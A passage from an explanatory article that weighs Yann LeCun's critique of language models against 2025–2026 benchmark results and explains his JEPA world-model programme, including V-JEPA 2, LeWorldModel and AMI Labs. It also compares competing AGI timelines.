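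People judged 96.4% of the main set correctly; guessing would give 50%. The best multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 55.6%, and V-JEPA 2, a video model of the type LeCun favours, reached 57.5%. V-JEPA 2's predecessor had scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which used much simpler scenes, but that success did not carry over to realistic scenes.

Video models have improved only slightly since. Researchers now often train a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's internal activity to find out what information it contains. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on several video models scored between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58% for a version of V-JEPA 2, although a probe on the same network identified the appearance of the scenes about 98% of the time. LeCun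 is right that the test is hard for language models, but the kind of model he prefers has not passed it.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison between the newest language models and people. It contains 522 questions about photographs and videos that an attentive adult can answer without expertise, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models and people answered in their own words. People got 93.1% right and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. On the physical and spatial questions, the scores were 94.9% and 53.6%. Without the photographs and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it was getting information from them.

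The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which every reviewer agreed, but a 40-point gap is too large for that to explain. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the models' failures to misjudging what was visible, such as size or direction, and only 5% to faulty logic. The gap is shrinking, as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30.0%.

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tests whether models can predict chain reactions from a single drawing. For example, a ball might knock over dominoes and drop into one end of a seesaw with spikes on it, and the model must say which people in the drawing die. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one small measurement. In one pair, the seesaw tips if the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide and stays put if it is 1.5. For the person whose fate depends on the measurement that differs, no model was right more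 than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Exact coordinates barely helped the Claude models that Ferrara tested this way. When the prompt spelled out the deciding calculation, the frontier models scored 80% to 92%. They could do the calculation but didn't identify it on their own. This is weaker evidence for LeCun than it seems, because Ferrara did not test any people, and the written calculation included speeds that nobody can see in a drawing.

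On Physion, an older test in which viewers watch the start of a video and predict whether two objects will touch, people are right 74.2% of the time, and 68.7% when the scene involves dominoes. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, found that V-JEPA 2 with a trained probe nearly matched the overall human score, at 73.2%. But its answer differed from the human majority's on 26.4% of the videos, while two halves of the human group differed on only 4.8%. The model was more accurate than people when one object was linked to another, and less accurate on dominoes and rolling objects. Similar overall scores can therefore hide different abilities, for LeCun's kind of model as much as for LLMs.

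Together, the tests support a weaker version of LeCun's 2024 claim. The best language model answers about half of Guo's questions correctly, so it has some understanding of the physical world. But it is far less reliable than an ordinary adult, and most of the other models score below 40%.

### Driving a car and clearing a table

LeCun's favourite evidence comes from everyday tasks. At ECCV he again cited the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours and the ten-year-old who clears a table at the first attempt. He said carmakers have billions of hours of recordings but still can't build a Level 5 car, one that drives itself anywhere a person could. In Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he repeated that nobody has built a Level 5 car or a robot that can do tasks without being trained for them.

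Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has carried passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020, and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its cars are Level 4, meaning they drive themselves within set areas and conditions. LeCun said that cars near this level rely heavily on hand engineering, including explicit models of their surroundings, and not mainly on imitating human drivers. He acknowledged that companies such as Wayve are trying to build systems that learn the whole task from data, but said they have not yet succeeded.

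LeCun's comparison mixes how well a system drives with how quickly it learned to. A teenager with 20 hours of practice isn't a Level 5 driver either, and probably couldn't be trusted to drive alone across an unfamiliar city in snow. LeCun has the better case on speed of learning, even though the teenager starts with 17 years of experience of moving objects and has watched adults drive. A language model also starts with enormous experience, and nobody has shown one learning to drive from 20 hours at the wheel. The ten-year-old has likewise seen thousands of tables cleared, but can turn that watching into action without practice, which current robots can't do reliably.

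Many robot developers nevertheless start from language models. Google DeepMind built RT-2 (2023) by further training a model of images and text to output robot movements as tokens, as it does words. OpenVLA (2024), an open robot controller, uses Meta's own Llama 2. The language model helps the robot recognise objects and follow instructions, and demonstrations teach it how to move. LeCun objects that learning by imitation takes huge amounts of data and works only for the task the data covers. The second claim is too strong, since the company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its controller π0.5, also built on a model of images and text, had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It had still trained on tidying, though, so it does not pass the ten-year-old's test.

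So language models may be a useful part of a robot. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's description of them as a "dead end", but much more consistent with his weaker claim that they are not enough.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, where LeCun also teaches, replied in July 2026 that AI already beats most people at most problems that can be solved on paper. For problems in words and symbols, this is hard to dispute after the year's results in mathematics, and LeCun doesn't deny AI's skill at them. But the claim holds only if "on paper" excludes many pictures. Most of Guo's photographs could be printed, and an ordinary adult would still answer the questions about them far better than any model tested. Wilson's reply also leaves out how much training people and AI each needed, which is how LeCun defines intelligence.

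## The world-model programme and its ten-year horizon

LeCun's alternative to an LLM is a machine that predicts the effects of its own actions. He described the design in a June 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and called its central component a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

### How a JEPA learns

Suppose a robot takes a picture, moves its arm and takes another picture. Training on this pair has four steps:

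1. A neural network called the encoder turns the first picture into a list of numbers, z₁, which is its encoding.
2. The encoder turns the second picture into z₂.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes z₁ and the action a₁ and produces a guess at the second encoding, ẑ₂.
4. The training program measures the error ‖ẑ₂ − z₂‖² and adjusts the networks to make it smaller.

A JEPA compares encoded representations of pictures rather than their pixels. If there is a tree behind the robot, nobody can predict where each leaf will be in the next picture, but a model that has to generate the picture still uses computation on the leaves. A JEPA's encoder can leave them out and keep the position of the robot's arm.

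Because the encoder is free to leave things out, it can reduce the error to zero by giving every picture the same encoding, such as a list of zeros. The predictor is then always right, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this failure collapse, and it is the design's main difficulty.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) describes several ways to prevent it. One is to use a trained encoder and keep it fixed. Another is to add a penalty for encodings that are too alike. LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University introduced one such penalty, SIGReg, in 2025. It picks random directions, records where each encoding falls along each direction, and penalises the encoder if the values don't form a bell curve. Identical encodings form a single spike, so the penalty is large.

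### How it plans

Suppose a gripper slides along a ruler and has to push a small block to the 10 cm mark. The gripper starts at 0 cm and the block at 5 cm. Each action moves the gripper 5 cm to the right or leaves it where it is. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the encoding is just the two positions, so the present is (0, 5). A photograph of the finished job gives the goal, (10, 10). The planner asks the predictor where each two-step plan would lead:

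| Plan | Predicted outcome | Squared distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | (0, 5) | 125 |
| right, stay | (5, 5) | 50 |
| stay, right | (5, 5) | 50 |
| right, right | (10, 10) | 0 |

It chooses the last plan, makes the first move, takes a new picture and plans again.

Real encodings have hundreds of unlabelled numbers. There are far too many plans to try them all, so the planner draws action sequences at random, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, draws new ones close to them and repeats.

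This is reasoning in the sense LeCun gave in 2024, a search over possible answers using a model of their effects. To look several steps ahead, the predictor has to work from its own earlier predictions, so its errors accumulate. LeCun attributes the same weakness to LLMs. The robot can correct these errors by taking a new picture, much as LLMs can correct theirs by checking against something outside the model.

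Searching for long plans also takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions per step, there are four two-step plans but about a million 20-step plans. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises LeCun's proposed solution, a hierarchy of JEPAs working at several timescales. A higher level would plan in large steps, such as getting to the airport, and each predicted result would become a goal for the level below.

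### V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel

The programme's largest published test came from FAIR in June 2025. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The model received clips with parts missing and predicted the encodings of those parts. To prevent collapse, the researchers took the target encodings from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

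Video shows what happens but doesn't label the actions that caused it. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including the arm's movements. They then used the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a controller that imitates demonstrations, over 20 trials per task:

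| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that training on video can reduce the amount of robot data a machine needs, which is a large part of LeCun's case. V-JEPA 2 did better at moving a cup than at only grasping one, even though moving a cup includes grasping it. The difference may be due to chance, given so few trials, or to the extra help the model had on the longer task.

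The help people gave the model matters for LeCun's argument. For each pick-and-place task, the researchers gave it three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The model worked towards each in turn on a fixed schedule, so people did the upper level of the planning. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that without these photographs, the task needs longer plans than their model can reliably make. They also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

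In March 2026, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues introduced *LeWorldModel*, a much smaller model with 15 million parameters that trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. They trained its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, with SIGReg as the only protection against collapse. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a competing model built on a large pretrained encoder.

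Maes and colleagues also tested how the model responded to unexpected events. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. So the model had learned something about how objects move, at least in its simulated worlds. Its plans still cover only short periods, and the researchers name hierarchical models as future work. The main results of LeCun's programme therefore still don't include hierarchical planning, which he said in 2024 that LLMs lacked.

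### A guarantee and a failed stress test

Two preprints from May 2026, both with LeCun among the authors, show how far theory and practice are apart.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) assume a world in which a few hidden quantities, such as positions and speeds, generate everything the camera records. They prove that under certain conditions the best possible encoder recovers those quantities exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection.

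Training favours encodings that change little from one moment to the next. Suppose a hidden quantity has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 with its own value a moment later. An undistorted copy keeps that correlation, while a quadratic distortion has only ρ² = 0.81 and a cubic one ρ³ ≈ 0.73. Any distortion lowers the correlation, so training favours the undistorted copy.

The proof assumes that the hidden quantities are independent and follow bell curves. Klindt and colleagues also proved that no other distribution gives the same guarantee in the class of worlds they studied. Many things that matter to a robot don't follow bell curves, such as whether a door is open or whether a gripper is touching a block. The theorem also allows each number in the encoding to mix several quantities, a problem that *DSReg*, a follow-up from October 2026, tries to fix.

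The other preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), is a benchmark. It uses a simulated task in which a model pushes a T-shaped block into position. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time under conditions like those in its training data. In a separate robustness test, its success rate fell from 50.8% to 6% when the researchers changed the background colour, and to between 12% and 26% when they changed the colour, size or shape of the block or the pusher.

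None of the colour changes affects the physics. They resemble the renamed actions in Mystery Blocksworld, which showed how much the LLMs of 2024 relied on familiar words. LeWorldModel relies on familiar colours in much the same way, though it is far smaller than those LLMs, so more varied training data may help. But LLMs' failures outside their training data can't be a reason to replace them with JEPAs if JEPAs also fail outside theirs.

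A less obvious but possibly more serious problem is that the size of a model's prediction error barely distinguished the plans that worked from those that failed. A JEPA learns by reducing that error, so better predictions may not be enough to produce better plans. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) proposes other measures, which generally track how well a model plans when the scene looks different.

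### A small JEPA against a 72-billion-parameter LLM

In October 2026 LeCun published what looks like a direct victory over LLMs. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports that a text JEPA with 109 million parameters beat every language model tested, the largest being Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion.

The test uses 1,024 captioned pictures to measure how closely a text model's encodings match a vision model's. The vision model encodes the pictures and the text model encodes the captions. For each picture, a program finds the ten most similar pictures and the ten captions most similar to its own caption, then counts how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. The JEPA averaged 1.84 out of ten and Qwen averaged 1.54, while chance would give about 0.1.

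So the JEPA sorts captions a little more like a vision model sorts pictures. The comparison did not measure whether either model can answer a question, write a program, reason or plan. The JEPA can't write a sentence by itself, and the researchers got their best captions by attaching a small Qwen language model to it. The mathematical analysis also leaves out predictors that take actions as input, the part of a world model needed for planning.

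The JEPA's training also drew on pictures. It learned by matching different descriptions of the same image, and an image-captioning program built on Meta's Llama 3 wrote two of the three descriptions. In a smaller experiment, the score fell from 1.07 to 0.60 without the captioner. One training run of the large model with a different setting scored 1.21, below Qwen.

A fairer comparison in the same paper holds the texts and the network's size fixed and changes only the training method. Next-token prediction scored 1.11, against 1.84 for the JEPA. This supports LeCun's view that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn what texts have in common with images. But Balestriero and LeCun also show that next-token prediction can be written as a kind of JEPA that matches the start of a document to what follows, so the two approaches seem less opposed than LeCun's speeches suggest.

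### From Meta to AMI Labs

The division of labour LeCun described in 2024 between FAIR and Meta's language-model group lasted about another year. In June 2025, the month it released V-JEPA 2, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang took over a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined FAIR with the teams that build language models. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR.

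LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November that he was leaving, as Dina reported. His company, AMI Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. LeCun is its executive chairman, and its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who had worked under LeCun at FAIR and co-founded the health-AI company Nabla. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), AMI Labs had about a dozen employees and no product in June.

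AMI Labs had still not announced a product in September. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president of world models, said at a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company has worked with partners to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. The October paper on text JEPAs, which lists AMI Labs as an affiliation of both authors, presents research, not a product.

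AMI Labs has no product after nine months, which is weak evidence against a company that set out to do years of research. Outsiders therefore have to judge the company by papers, most of which come from LeCun's university collaborators.

LeCun's own programme has largely moved out of Meta. Rabbat was one of the V-JEPA 2 paper's two contact authors, and none of the four 2026 papers by LeCun described above lists Meta as an affiliation. Meta still has V-JEPA 2, whose code is public, and may well have other work on world models under way.

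### World models that generate pictures

Other companies are building world models that generate the pixels or the scene, which LeCun advises against. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, makes Marble, which creates environments for games, film effects and robotics. World Labs' Atlas and Runway's Praxis-1 also work this way. Success for such models would show that AI needs world models, as LeCun argues, but that they don't have to avoid predicting pixels.

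The vagueness of the term "world model" makes progress hard to judge. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in the Chinese article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026) on the site Huxiu, observes that the term has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. Nobody has settled how much of the world such a model should cover. A program that draws a convincing room and one that predicts where a cup will fall can both be called world models.

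LeCun told MIT Technology Review that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future "will fail". That is too strong, because a generator can draw one plausible arrangement of leaves without predicting the real position of each one. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, learned a generative model of the game Minecraft from recordings and practised inside that model. It then mined diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. That is far longer than any task in the JEPA papers, although Minecraft is much more orderly than a real kitchen and the training used information about which tasks had succeeded.

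The better argument for JEPA is that it needs less computing time. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to control the same robot arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, while considering ten times as many plans at each step, and succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. Nvidia had not built Cosmos for this, and its speed will improve. Still, a robot can choose an action without generating a detailed picture of every option, and this is JEPA's clearest advantage. At the ICML conference in July 2026, Pascale Fung of AMI Labs claimed more broadly that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models, as 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁* reported. The robot results support her claim only for short tasks.

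### 2034 and other dates

The ten-year horizon the Financial Times gave in May 2024 ends in about 2034. That is closer to LeCun's earliest date than to his best guess, since he had told Fridman that a decade was the minimum.

The results so far give little help in judging the ten-year horizon. METR can plot the length of tasks that LLMs complete and extend the trend line. JEPA has no comparable line because world-model researchers have mostly used different tasks and different versions of each other's code. The benchmark by Maes and colleagues could provide one if researchers test later models on it. For now, predictions about whether JEPA will reach human level by 2034 are mostly guesses.

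LeCun has also given dates for the decline of LLMs. At Davos in January 2025, he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them as the central component of an AI system. In May 2026, Bloomberg reportedly wrote that he expected them to be obsolete for most uses within five years. If so, his deadline moved from 2030 to 2031. These forecasts are easier to test than "never", but they are not about human-level AI, since a better design could replace LLMs and still fall well short of human intelligence.

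In June 2026 LeCun told CNBC that general, reliable agents will not exist until they are based on world models, according to the Chinese site Wallstreetcn's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026). He gave no date for this, and "reliable" can be read in many ways.

Google DeepMind's leaders expect to reach their goals much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or by late 2029. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally estimating 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

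Legg, Hassabis and LeCun are predicting different things. Legg's minimal AGI is roughly a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Almost everyone would fail that test, whereas most people pass LeCun's favourite tests, learning to drive and clearing a table. Legg could therefore be right about 2028 and LeCun about 2034. LeCun's prediction is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's, because learning a new task quickly is a cognitive ability, and a system that needed thousands of demonstrations to clear a table would not have the full range.
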